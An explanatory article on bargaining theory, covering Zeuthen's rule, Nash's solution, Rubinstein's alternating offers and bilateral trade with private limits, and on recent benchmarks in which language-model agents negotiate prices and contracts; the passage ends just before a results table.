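# Do capable AI agents concede and compromise when they negotiate?

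## What a concession is, and the argument that a strong optimizer never makes one

Negotiation is the process by which parties who want different things look for terms that all of them will accept. Economists have had a mathematical theory of it since 1950, and more recently researchers have had language-model agents negotiate. These agents are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that act over many turns by sending messages and calling software tools. Both the theory and the experiments bear on whether an agent that is excellent at getting what it wants ever has a reason to give ground. It can seem that it doesn't, because giving ground looks like losing.

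The sale of a bicycle illustrates most of the terms. The seller would accept 60 or more, and the buyer would pay up to 100. Neither knows the other's limit. The seller first asks for 110, and the buyer first offers 50.

If they fail to agree, the seller keeps the bicycle and the buyer keeps the money. What a party gets without a deal is its disagreement payoff, which we set to zero for both. The limits of 60 and 100 are the reservation prices, the worst price each party would accept. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal, and this range is the zone of possible agreement. The surplus is the total gain from a deal over no deal, here 100 − 60 = 40. The price determines how the surplus is split, but not its size. At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so at 75 the seller gains 15 and the buyer 25. The seller's surplus share is then 15/40,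 or 37.5%.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions to score models that trade goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test built on business-school cases, extends them to contracts with several terms, such as a salary, a start date and an office. Each side's surplus is the contract's value to that side minus the value of its best alternative elsewhere, and its share is its surplus divided by the sum of both surpluses.

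The economist Abhinay Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, defines a bargaining situation as one in which the parties have a common interest in co-operating but conflicting interests over how to do it. In the bicycle sale, the seller and buyer both want a deal in the zone, but they disagree about which price it should be.

### Concession, compromise, capitulation and plain error

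Both opening offers lie outside the zone. The seller would rather keep the bicycle than take 50, and the buyer will not pay 110, so no sale can happen unless each moves by at least 10. People still open this way, partly because an opening offer can act as an anchor, bringing the final terms closer to it.

A concession is a move from one's current demand to one that is worse for oneself and better for the other side, as when the seller comes down to 95. The new terms are worse for the seller if the buyer accepts them, but offering them may still be a good decision. *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2011) reports that the psychologist Dean Pruitt defined negotiation as a process in which the parties first voice contradictory demands and then move toward agreement by conceding or searching for new alternatives.

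A compromise is an agreement in which each side gets less than it first demanded. For example, a seller who asks for 110 and a buyer who offers 50 might compromise on 80. People often use "concession" and "compromise" interchangeably. *Making Concessions in Negotiation*, a guide for practitioners from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes concessions as "the compromises or adjustments" that a negotiator makes to the original demands. The distinction is useful because a seller can make four concessions and still reach no compromise if the buyer leaves.

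Capitulation means accepting the other side's full demand. It can be a poor result without being irrational. If the buyer had opened at 65 and the seller had accepted at once, the seller would have capitulated but still gained 5 compared with not selling.

Accepting 55, by contrast, leaves the seller worse off than making no sale. A concession gives up part of the surplus for a better chance of getting the rest, and below 60 the seller has no surplus to give up, so accepting 55 is a mistake. (If the seller took 55 to win a customer's later business, the seller's true limit was below 60.) Bergemann and colleagues classify any deal beyond a party's own limit as a violation, whereas walking away counts as zero and breaks no rule.

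Generosity is harder to identify from the outside. A seller who has an offer of 80 for a bicycle but lets a neighbour have it for 65 may care about the neighbour, in which case 65 could be the best available outcome for the seller. A calculating seller who doubts that anyone will pay more than 65 might also drop to that price, and so might a confused one. The price record is the same in all three cases, so a falling price shows that the seller conceded but not why. This becomes a problem when the seller is a language model.

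Some researchers classify moves purely by their effect on the two sides' payoffs. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), which logs negotiations between people and a robot, distinguishes concessions from "selfish" moves, "nice" moves (which benefit the other side without making the mover worse off) and "unfortunate" moves (which hurt both). When the two sides negotiate only over a price, the only possible moves are selfish ones and concessions, because whatever one side gains, the other loses. Nice moves are possible only when the negotiation covers at least two issues.

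### The argument in three premises

A strong optimizer is an agent that reliably picks the action with the highest expected value by its own goals, whatever they are. An action's expected value is the sum of the payoffs of its possible results, each weighted by how likely it is.

A strong optimizer need not be selfish. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses the example of bargaining between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want less suffering in it. Neither group wants anything for itself, but the two could still bargain very hard against each other. A strong optimizer working for a famine charity would likewise push for as much grain as it could get.

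A strong optimizer also can't necessarily dictate terms. It chooses the best action available to it, but it doesn't control the buyer's answer. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that intelligence, debating skill, money and physical strength are not general advantages in bargaining, and are often disadvantages. A sophisticated negotiator, for example, may struggle to look as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. Schelling also described a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and who is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

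With the terms fixed, the argument that a strong optimizer never concedes goes like this:

1. A concession lowers the payoff of whoever makes it.
2. A strong optimizer never lowers its own expected payoff.
3. A sufficiently strong optimizer can make the other side yield.

So a sufficiently strong optimizer has no reason to concede, and never does.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about making the other side yield, which does more than explain how an agent that refuses to budge still gets deals. "Payoff" in the first premise naturally means the value of the terms on offer, but the second premise is about *expected* payoff, and a concession can lower one while raising the other. Suppose the seller has come down to 95, has one offer left, and would gain 35 from a sale at 95 or 20 from a sale at 80. If the seller thinks the buyer has a 30% chance of accepting 95 and a 90% chance of accepting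 80, standing firm is worth 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 and conceding is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so a strong optimizer concedes purely out of self-interest. If the chance of acceptance at 95 is instead 95%, standing firm is worth 33.25, more than even a certain sale at 80, so a seller with the same goals and ability holds firm because the buyer is more likely to give in.

Schelling put the point in a sentence when asking why anybody makes the final concession: "Because he thinks the other will not."

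By definition, a strong optimizer never knowingly lowers its own expected payoff, so no experiment could refute that part of the argument, although only experiments can show whether a given language model comes close to being a strong optimizer. Whether a concession lowers expected payoff is also a theoretical question, which can be answered once we specify what each side knows and how much each side loses from delay. The arithmetic above shows that a concession need not lower it, and the formal models show when it does.

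We can reject the claim that a strong optimizer can always make others yield without any data, because two strong optimizers can negotiate with each other, and they cannot both make the other yield. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which founded the mathematical theory of bargaining, describes an idealised pair of this kind, both highly rational, equal in bargaining skill, and fully informed of each other's preferences. Muthoo adds that if neither side lost anything by haggling, each could keep demanding its favourite terms, and the likely result would be deadlock.

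The claim therefore has to be about relative strength, or about particular kinds of counterpart. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post on how advanced AIs might use binding commitments against each other, describes an agent called Alice who demands everything if she can prove that the other agent's program would eventually accept her demands. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Alice takes the whole prize from a counterpart built to yield. If the counterpart follows the same rule as Alice, she can't prove that it would yield, because the rule never accepts less than half, and each gets half. We need evidence to know how often real counterparts, human or artificial, resemble the yielding kind, and whether today's models can recognise them.

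### How researchers test language models at the bargaining table

In the typical experiment, each side gets private instructions. Bergemann and colleagues tell each model its role, its reservation price, its payoff formula and what the item is, but not the other side's reservation price. The seller posts a price, the buyer answers, and the two alternate for at most ten rounds. The models make binding offers through one tool and chat through another, because a price in free text could be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Each model also writes out reasoning that its counterpart never sees. Either side can quit using another tool. In 200 of the 600 listings, the buyer's reservation price is below the seller's, so quitting is the right result and any agreement violates at least one side's reservation price.

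The same instruction also advises the model to open aggressively, make each concession smaller than the last, and be ready to walk away. A model that makes smaller and smaller concessions under this prompt may be following that advice. Prompts like this make it harder to tell how a model would negotiate without such advice.

Zhu and colleagues instead have the two sides negotiate in ordinary messages over six rounds. At the end, each side writes out the agreed contract in a fixed format, and a program converts the terms into payoffs. If they reach no deal or their contracts don't match, each side gets the value of its outside alternative.

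The choice of opponent matters a good deal. A model can play a copy of itself, which shows whether two agents with the same habits reach a deal or get stuck. It can also play other models, or people, as in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues ran with MBA students. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, object that when two language models negotiate, the score can't show whether a good result for one reflects its own skill or the other's weakness. They instead use a fixed program as the opponent. It has a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), and it accepts, counters or leaves according to set probabilities. A language model only puts the program's moves into words. Every agent tested faces the same 1,800 negotiations, which makes comparisons clean, but the opponent can concede only as its formula allows.

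Another option is to compare models with a game-theoretic solution. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, uses one in which rational parties agree within two rounds whenever there is anything to gain. In other studies, the model is not a party to the dispute. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews studies that use models as advisers or coaches, and itself places the model in a neutral role between the two sides. Such studies provide less evidence about whether a model itself makes concessions.

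Three measures recur in the results. The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. Surplus share is defined as in the bicycle sale. The concession rate, as Bergemann and colleagues compute it for a seller, is the size of a price cut divided by the distance from the current price to the seller's limit, so the cut from 110 to 95 is 15/50, or 30%. Surplus share usually covers only completed deals, which makes stubborn negotiators look more successful than they are. A seller who takes 75% of the surplus but closes 60% of possible deals averages 45% overall, while one who takes half and closes 98% averages 49%.

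The studies also tested models of different ages. Bergemann and colleagues tested five models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *PieArena* includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the newest models in *TERMS-Bench* are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from the first half of 2026. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) also warns that results can shift with the choice of model and the test configuration, which makes it risky to compare figures across studies.

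Conceding and exploitation are two of the four behaviours to look for in the transcripts. According to the argument, a sufficiently strong optimizer never concedes. An agent exploits its counterpart when it gains a larger share than an equally able counterpart would have given up, because this one made a mistake. For example, if a competent buyer would have settled near 80, but this buyer reveals a limit of 100 and pays 97, the seller gains about 17 through exploitation. A large share alone does not prove exploitation, since an agent can also get one through patience or a good alternative to the deal.

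A negotiator bluffs by signaling an intention, an alternative or a limit that it does not have, as when the seller invents a rival offer of 90. Researchers can check a claimed limit against the negotiator's private instruction, but a claimed intention is harder to check. Schelling imagines a buyer who says he is determined not to pay more than $16,000 for a house, though the seller knows it is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller gives in, it is unclear whether the buyer fooled anyone, because he may have meant what he said.

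Holding out means keeping a demand unchanged at the risk of delay or no deal. To the buyer, a seller who holds out at 95 looks the same as a seller whose limit is 95, so the buyer has to guess which one it is.

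## Why rational bargainers give ground when payoffs are known

Lowering the price from 95 to 80 raised the bicycle seller's expected payoff, but that result depended on our assumption about how likely the buyer was to accept each price. Bargaining theory aims to derive each side's responses from the payoffs. In the simplest case, each side knows what every deal is worth to both.

### Zeuthen's rule

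Suppose Ada and Ben have to divide a pot of 100, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. Ada demands 70, which leaves Ben 30. Ben demands 60, which leaves Ada 40. In *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare*, Zeuthen (1930) proposed a way to tell which of them should concede.

Ada can accept the 40 on offer or insist on 70. If she insists, she gets 70 when Ben gives in and nothing when he walks out. If *p* is the probability that he walks out, insisting is worth (1 − *p*) × 70. This is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 30/70, or about 0.43. That figure is her risk limit, the highest chance of breakdown she would run rather than take Ben's offer. In general:

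risk limit = (value of own offer − value of the other side's offer) / (value of own offer − disagreement payoff)

Each party's limit is what it loses by giving in divided by what it loses if the talks fail. Ben's limit is (60 − 30)/60 = 0.50. Under the rule, the side with the lower limit concedes, so Ada does.

In *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, Endriss (2006) says a concession under this rule should be large enough that the other side has to make the next one. If Ada came down to 60, the two limits would be equal, so she goes to 59. Her limit is then 19/59 = 0.322 and Ben's is 19/60 = 0.317. Now Ben has to move, and they take turns conceding until both ask for 50.

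Ada started in the weaker position because her larger demand left Ben so little that he could risk losing it. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) argue that bargainers in general restrain their claims to avoid a weak position. So even an agent that cares only about its own payoff can have a reason to ask for less.

The disagreement payoff matters as much as the demands. If Ada has another offer worth 20, her limit rises to 30/(70 − 20) = 0.60, and Ben has to concede instead, even though neither their abilities nor their demands have changed.

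### Why the rule leads to Nash's solution

In his 1950 theory, Nash asked what conditions a reasonable settlement should satisfy, and left out offers and counteroffers. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) lists four conditions. The settlement should not depend on the scale used to measure each side's payoffs. No other deal should be better for one side without being worse for the other. Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen should not change the settlement. If the two sides are in identical positions, they should get identical results.

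The only settlement that satisfies all four is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution. For the bicycle, the product is (*p* − 60) × (100 − *p*), where *p* is the price. It is highest at a price of 80, where it equals 20 × 20 = 400. At 75 it is 15 × 25 = 375. If Ada has her outside offer of 20, the product is (*x* − 20) × (100 − *x*), where *x* is her share of the pot. This product is highest at 60, so the better alternative raises her share from 50 to 60.

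Harsanyi (1956) connected the two theories in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*. When the disagreement payoffs are zero, Ada's risk limit is 1 − 40/70 and Ben's is 1 − 30/60. Hers is lower exactly when 40/70 > 30/60, or equivalently when 40 × 60 > 70 × 30. The left side is the product of the two shares under Ben's proposal, 2,400, and the right side is the product under Ada's, 2,100. The person whose proposal has the smaller product therefore has to concede, and must offer a split with a larger product than the other's to make the other person concede next. Ada's move to 59 raises her product to 59 × 41 = 2,419, Ben's reply of 58 raises his to 2,436, and the concessions continue until the product reaches its maximum of 50 × 50 = 2,500.

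The payoffs in these formulas are utilities, which need not be proportional to money. Suppose Ada's utility is the square root of the amount she gets. Each extra unit then matters less to her, and ending up with nothing is especially bad. The product is largest when she gets about 33 of the 100. She may reason as well as Ben does and still get half as much because she is more afraid of losing the deal.

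Zeuthen's rule is weak because nothing compels the bargainers to follow it. To maximise her expected payoff, Ada should give in if Ben's chance of refusing is above her risk limit, but this doesn't require her to compare her limit with his. Endriss explains that Harsanyi had to add assumptions about how the sides estimate each other's behaviour to justify that comparison. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) objects that such schemes need an outside arbiter to force the players through the steps.

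*Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* (Dias and Vetschera, 2019) points out that each side in the model worries that the other will quit, yet neither is considering quitting itself. If no deal is the worst outcome for both, neither should ever quit, so there is no risk of breakdown for the limits to measure. The paper changes the model so that new outside offers can turn up during the talks, which gives each side a reason to leave. It also lets each side expect the talks to continue after its next offer. A side that is more confident about where the talks will end makes smaller concessions and gets a better deal. If both are equally confident, the process still converges on Nash's solution.

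### Rubinstein's model: agreement without haggling

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) removed the need for an arbiter by modeling every move as a player's choice. Ada proposes a division of a pie of size 1. Ben accepts it or rejects it and makes his own proposal, and they keep alternating with no fixed end. Each player has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies their payoff for every round of waiting. With a factor of 0.9, a slice that arrives one round later is worth 10% less.

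We can find the solution by asking what each player would get by waiting. Call Ada's share *x* when she proposes and Ben's share *y* when he does, and let *d1* and *d2* be their discount factors. Ben will accept anything worth at least as much as waiting a round to make his own proposal, which is *d2* × *y*. Ada has no reason to offer more, so *x* = 1 − *d2* × *y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − *d1* × *x*. Substituting one equation into the other gives the first proposer's share:

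*x* = (1 − *d2*) / (1 − *d1* × *d2*)

| Ada's discount factor | Ben's discount factor | Ada's share (proposes first) | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.497 |

Ben accepts at once, because he knows that rejecting would get him nothing better, and Ada knows exactly how much she has to offer him. A transcript would show Ada never lowering her demand and Ben giving in to her opening offer. Yet when their factors are both 0.9, she has left him 47% of the pie. She gave ground before making her first offer, when she worked out what he would refuse. So a strong optimizer can make no visible concessions and still not get everything it wants. A long series of concessions is a sign that the real situation differs from the model in some way.

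The formula has no term for intelligence because it assumes that both players reason perfectly. They differ in how much they lose from delay. When Ben's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8, his share of the pie drops by 18 percentage points, though he has made no mistake. Rubinstein also considers players who each lose a fixed amount every round. If the first proposer loses even slightly less per round than the other player, the first proposer gets the whole pie, and it is rational for the other player to give in to that extreme demand.

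Outside options work differently here than in Zeuthen's rule. Suppose Ben can leave after any offer from Ada and take something else. If both discount factors are 0.9, an alternative worth 0.40 makes no difference, because he is already getting 0.47. If the alternative is worth 0.60, Ada has to offer him 0.60. In Nash's solution, even a poor alternative changes the terms, because it is what a party gets if the talks collapse. Which version fits depends on whether Ben chooses when to leave or the talks can fail without anyone choosing to end them.

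The two theories do converge in one case. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) cites a 1986 result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky for bargaining in which talks may break down after each round. As the probability of a breakdown approaches zero, the alternating-offers solution approaches Nash's.

### What the result assumes

The players in Rubinstein's model know each other's payoffs and discount factors, and each knows that the other knows them. Without that knowledge, Ada couldn't calculate the smallest offer that Ben would accept. Private information gives both sides reasons to test each other with offers, and it is the usual explanation for gradual haggling.

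The order of moves also matters. When both factors are 0.9, Ada gets 5 extra points only because she makes the first offer, and this advantage almost disappears when the factors rise to 0.99. She could ask for nearly everything if the rules ended the talks after her first offer, as in the ultimatum game.

Finally, neither player can make a binding commitment. Ben might announce that he'll reject anything below 0.60, but once Ada has offered 0.47, carrying out the threat would leave him worse off. In Rubinstein's solution, a threat matters only if the player would still want to carry it out when the time came. In the seminar with Kuhn, Harsanyi credits this type of refinement to Reinhard Selten, who saw that a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own) could still contain irrational strategies. If Ben could bind himself to his threat, Ada would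 do best to offer him 0.60.

Even with full information, some models don't guarantee immediate agreement. *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model* has the two sides play another game in each period that passes without a deal, as when a union decides every week whether to strike. If the players are patient enough, there can be several equilibria, some of them wasteful, and fully rational players can delay agreement. Some versions of the model have only one equilibrium, in which the players agree immediately.

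### When two equally strong optimizers meet

Two optimizers in identical positions split the pot evenly under Nash's solution, and almost evenly under Rubinstein's. The economist Rasmusen gives a reason to expect this. In his model, being tougher raises the chance of breakdown, and whoever has the larger share loses more from a breakdown. That player therefore has less incentive to be tough, and equal players end up splitting the pot exactly 50–50.

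Equal ability doesn't imply equal shares, though. Making Ben smarter wouldn't help him against a more patient Ada, but a better alternative or a way to lose less by waiting might.

Endriss points out that Zeuthen's rule is almost stable, but fails when both sides have the same risk limit at the last step. Suppose Ada and Ben can divide the pot only 60–40 or 40–60, and each demands 60. Under the rule, both should concede. If they do, a coin toss decides the division, and each gets 50 on average. But if Ada is sure that Ben will concede, she can get 60 by holding out. Ben can reason the same way, and if both hold out, both get nothing.

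Endriss notes that the players can restore stability by choosing at random whether to hold out, though they then lose some deals. In this example, the stable solution that treats both players alike is for each to hold out 20% of the time. They then fail to agree in 4% of cases, even though neither has made a mistake, and each expects a payoff of 48 instead of 50.

A one-step protocol from the computer scientists Rosenschein and Zlotkin, described by Endriss, avoids this loss. Each side submits a single proposal, and the one with the larger product of gains wins, with a coin toss for ties. Ada and Ben would submit 60–40 and 40–60, toss a coin, and always reach a deal, but both have to accept the procedure beforehand.

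### Language models against Rubinstein's formula

People don't follow the formula closely. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave human players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. The players were also biased toward refusing unfair offers.

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) compared the formula with the prices that two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now several generations old, agreed on. One copy played the seller of an item and the other the buyer. The seller opened, and the two took turns to make an offer, accept, reject or leave. Before each message, the model wrote out its strategy, and a program removed this text before passing the message on. In the runs that test the formula, the prompts told each side the other's limit. The seller's limit was always 1,000,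 while the buyer's ranged from 1,000 to 2,900.

The researchers didn't give the models discount factors but inferred them from the prices. In one version they told the agents to be patient, and in the other they told them, "You are a busy agent, and you want to close the deal quickly." If both sides have the same factor *d*, the formula gives the seller a share of 1/(1 + *d*). The busy sellers averaged 78% of the surplus, which implies a factor of 0.28, and the patient sellers averaged 63%, which implies 0.59. With a buyer's limit of 2,000, those shares correspond to prices of 1,780 and 1,630.

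Several features of the results fit the theory. The seller, who moved first, got more of the surplus, and this advantage shrank when both sides were more patient. The seller's share also stayed roughly constant as the surplus grew, as the theory predicts if the share depends only on patience. Deng and colleagues calculated their averages only from runs with a buyer's limit of at least 2,000, where the shares had stabilized. When the buyer knew both limits and the seller knew only its own, the busy seller's advantage disappeared and the price was close to the midpoint.

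This is weaker support than it first appears. Any seller's share between 50% and 100% corresponds to some discount factor between 0 and 1, so calculating the factor from the price can't show that the formula is wrong. The share would also be constant if the seller habitually asked for about three-quarters of the surplus and the buyer habitually agreed. An inferred factor of 0.59 would mean that an agent told to be patient loses 41% of its payoff with every round of delay, which is hard to believe. Anchoring on the opening price seems at least as good an explanation.

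The two prompts differ in more than patience. The patient version tells each agent to keep negotiating after it receives an acceptable offer, and to treat the other side's limit as a sort of target. The busy version has neither instruction. Deng and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept rather than a judgment of any model. In earlier trials, their agents sometimes compromised on their own limits, and the team added repeated instructions to prevent this.

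A stricter test would give the two sides different discount factors and check whether the split changes accordingly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, published in July 2026, comes closer to this. Its nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, received both sides' discount factors in their prompts. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, so the study isn't a pure test of Rubinstein's model and uses a benchmark that accounts for this private information.

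The splits moved in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. When the buyer's factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer's benchmark share of the surplus was about 13%, but buyers got 40%. When the factors were reversed, the benchmark share was 91%, and buyers got 71%. In these extreme cases, all nine models reached splits closer to even than the benchmark. Going first made almost no difference. Buyers got 54% when they opened and 53% when they didn't.

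The experimental factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation and the models' capability for 8%, which is limited evidence that patience matters more than intelligence. Each model also played a copy of itself in these runs, so the 8% doesn't measure any advantage from being more capable than one's counterpart.

The models did worst on speed, taking 2.98 rounds on average against 1.25 in the benchmark. The strongest models were slower than the weakest, at 3.25 rounds against 2.75. After discounting, delay, poor terms and failed deals together lost about a third of the available surplus. The strong models found better contracts in the extra rounds, capturing 98.9% of the undiscounted surplus against 91.0% for the weakest group. But under the payoffs in their prompts, they lost more by haggling than they gained,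 which a strong optimizer would have avoided.

How patient these agents are also depends partly on their instructions. A company can tell its agent to act as if delay costs the company less, or more, than it really does. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* finds that the best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling.

An agent that can calculate the Rubinstein share may still have good reason to demand less. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a bargaining agent that calculates this share and then limits its demands based on what real opponents accept. When the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and its opponent's is 0.4, the formula gives the agent 94% of the pot and the opponent 6%. The agent instead offers at least 37% to a human and 26% to another AI agent, because people often reject lopsided splits even when doing so leaves them worse off. If an opponent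 rejects an offer, the agent raises the next one.

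## Gradual concessions when reservation prices are private

In Rubinstein's model, Ada never has to lower her demand, because she can calculate the least that Ben will accept. The bicycle seller can't do this without knowing the buyer's limit, and asking for it won't help much, since a buyer who would pay 100 does better by saying 80. Possajennikov and Saran (2018) explain in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* that misstating a limit can bring either side a better price but makes a deal less likely. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, hidden information is a leading explanation for costly delays in bargaining, such as those in strikes, lawsuits and wars.

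### Why ideal reasoners still lose deals

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that perfect reasoning doesn't prevent these losses. Their theorem covers one seller and one buyer bargaining over one object. Each knows its own limit, but only the range of the other's limit and how likely each value is. The two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worth making. If both act in their own interest, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money, then no set of bargaining rules produces a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

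The theorem covers every possible bargaining procedure, from sealed bids to a week of haggling. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove it using the revelation principle. For any bargaining game, one can imagine a machine that asks both players for their limits and then plays the strategies that ideal players with those limits would use. Lying would only make the machine play a strategy suited to the wrong limit, so both players may as well tell the truth. It is therefore enough to show that no machine that gives both players reason to be honest can make every worthwhile trade.

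Such a machine fails because getting both sides to tell the truth costs more than the trade itself can fund. Neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to lie if their own price doesn't depend on what they say. For the bicycle, this would mean charging the buyer the seller's limit of 60 and paying the seller the buyer's limit of 100. Both would then tell the truth, but someone else would have to supply the missing 40. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* gives the same reason in general terms, which is that each side needs a reward for revealing what it knows.

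The theorem has exceptions. Suppose the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal odds. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale, because the only worthwhile sale is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3. But if there is even a small chance of limits everywhere in between, no rule can achieve this.

### How much two ideal bargainers lose

Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) analyses a game in which the buyer and seller each write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade. Suppose each side's reservation price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

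Consider a seller with a limit of 0.3 who expects buyers' offers to be spread evenly up to 0.75. If the seller raises the asking price slightly, half of the increase goes into the price of every sale that still happens. But the seller also loses the sales in which the buyer's offer had only just been high enough. The best asking price *a* for a seller with limit *c* balances the two effects:

*a* − *c* = (0.75 − *a*) / 2, which gives *a* = (2/3)*c* + 1/4

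A seller with a limit of 0.3 asks for 0.45. By the same reasoning, a buyer with limit *v* offers (2/3)*v* + 1/12. These two strategies are best replies to each other, and they lead to a sale only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

The bicycle sale fits this example if each limit could be anywhere from 40 to 120. The seller, whose limit is 60, asks for about 73 and the buyer, whose limit is 100, offers about 87, so they trade at 80. If the buyer's limit were 75, the buyer would offer 70 and they would not trade, even though a price of 67 would have suited both.

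The two sides complete only 9 of every 16 worthwhile trades, or 56%. The trades they miss are the least valuable ones, so they still capture about 84% of the possible gains (an average of 9/64 out of 1/6). Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules would do better in this example. Two strong optimizers would therefore lose at least about 16% of the possible gains, however well they reasoned, because each can gain by overstating its position.

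People sometimes do better by being less strategic. Possajennikov and Saran report that in earlier experiments with evenly spread limits, players' offers mostly matched Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution. When players could talk beforehand, they captured more of the gains from trade than the theoretical maximum, mainly by telling each other their limits or agreeing on a single price. In Possajennikov and Saran's own experiment, the seller's limit was 10 or 70 and the buyer's was 30 or 90, and players could in theory have completed every worthwhile trade. The participants failed to do so even after talking face to face, partly because some lied.

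If the parties can keep talking, private information may delay deals rather than prevent them. In Peter Cramton's *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984), bargainers have to communicate some of their private information before they can agree, and they often trade only after a delay that reduces their gains. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023) describe a later model of Cramton's in which the parties trade whenever there is any surplus, but late enough to waste some of it. Delay can be informative because a buyer who would gain 40 from the bicycle loses more by waiting than one who would gain 5. A buyer's willingness to wait is therefore evidence of a low limit.

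### Conceding to find the other side's limit

A seller can use this difference by starting high and coming down. Suppose the bicycle seller, whose limit is 60, thinks there is a 40% chance that the buyer's limit is 100 and a 60% chance that it is 80. The seller can make two offers. For simplicity, suppose also that waiting a round halves the deal's value to the buyer but doesn't change its value to the seller.

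If the seller insists on 100, the expected gain is 0.4 × 40 = 16. If the seller asks for 80 at once, either buyer accepts and the gain is 20. The seller does better by asking for 90 and then dropping to 80 if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a limit of 100 accepts 90 and gains 10, because waiting for 80 would be worth no more than that (half of 20). A buyer with a limit of 80 refuses 90 and accepts 80. The seller's expected gain is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24.

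The drop from 90 to 80 is a concession by a seller who is maximising expected profit. The seller learned that 80 was the right price for this buyer only when the buyer refused 90.

The method depends on buyers disliking delay. If waiting reduced the buyer's gain by only 10%, a buyer with a limit of 100 would wait for the second offer unless the first was 82 or less. The seller's expected gain would fall to 20.8, hardly more than from asking for 80 immediately. Buyers learn to wait when a seller is known to make quick concessions.

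Programmers of automated negotiators have often used a formula to set the pace of concessions. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes the standard one, which comes from Faratin and colleagues. After a fraction *t* of the available time has passed, the agent has moved a fraction *t*^(1/β) of the way from its opening offer to its final one. An agent with β below 1 concedes late and is called Boulware, while one with β above 1 concedes early and is called a Conceder.

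For a bicycle seller who opens at 110 and is prepared to end at 60, the formula gives these asking prices:

| Time passed | Late-conceding (β = 0.4) | Steady (β = 1) | Early-conceding (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 109 | 100 | 81 |
| 50% | 101 | 85 | 70 |
| 80% | 81 | 70 | 64 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Faratin and colleagues left the choice of β to the programmer. Nguyen and colleagues calculate it from the gap between a freight broker's lowest rate and its target rate for a load. When the gap is small, the broker has little to gain by haggling, so it concedes early to secure a truck. It concedes late when the gap is large. In simulations, this rule saved the broker at least as much as the best fixed curves on loads with medium and wide gaps. It also matched the savings and agreement rates of GPT-OSS 20B, a small language model that set prices freely.

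In its basic form, the curve depends only on time. A seller following it would make the same cuts whether the buyer had just refused firmly or hinted at paying more, so the curve uses none of the information that makes conceding worthwhile in the example with two offers. Similarly, a language model might concede in response to the other side's position or just out of habit.

### What happened in a tournament of five models

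In a study from April 2026, Bergemann and colleagues ran the largest test described here so far of language models haggling with private limits. Each of five models from 2025 played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Both sides could look up the item's past price range. The researchers drew the seller's limit from between 60% and 90% of the item's lowest past price, and the buyer's from a much wider band.

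The table covers the 400 listings where a worthwhile deal was possible. The opening is the seller's first price divided by the seller's limit. The concession rates are averages per round.

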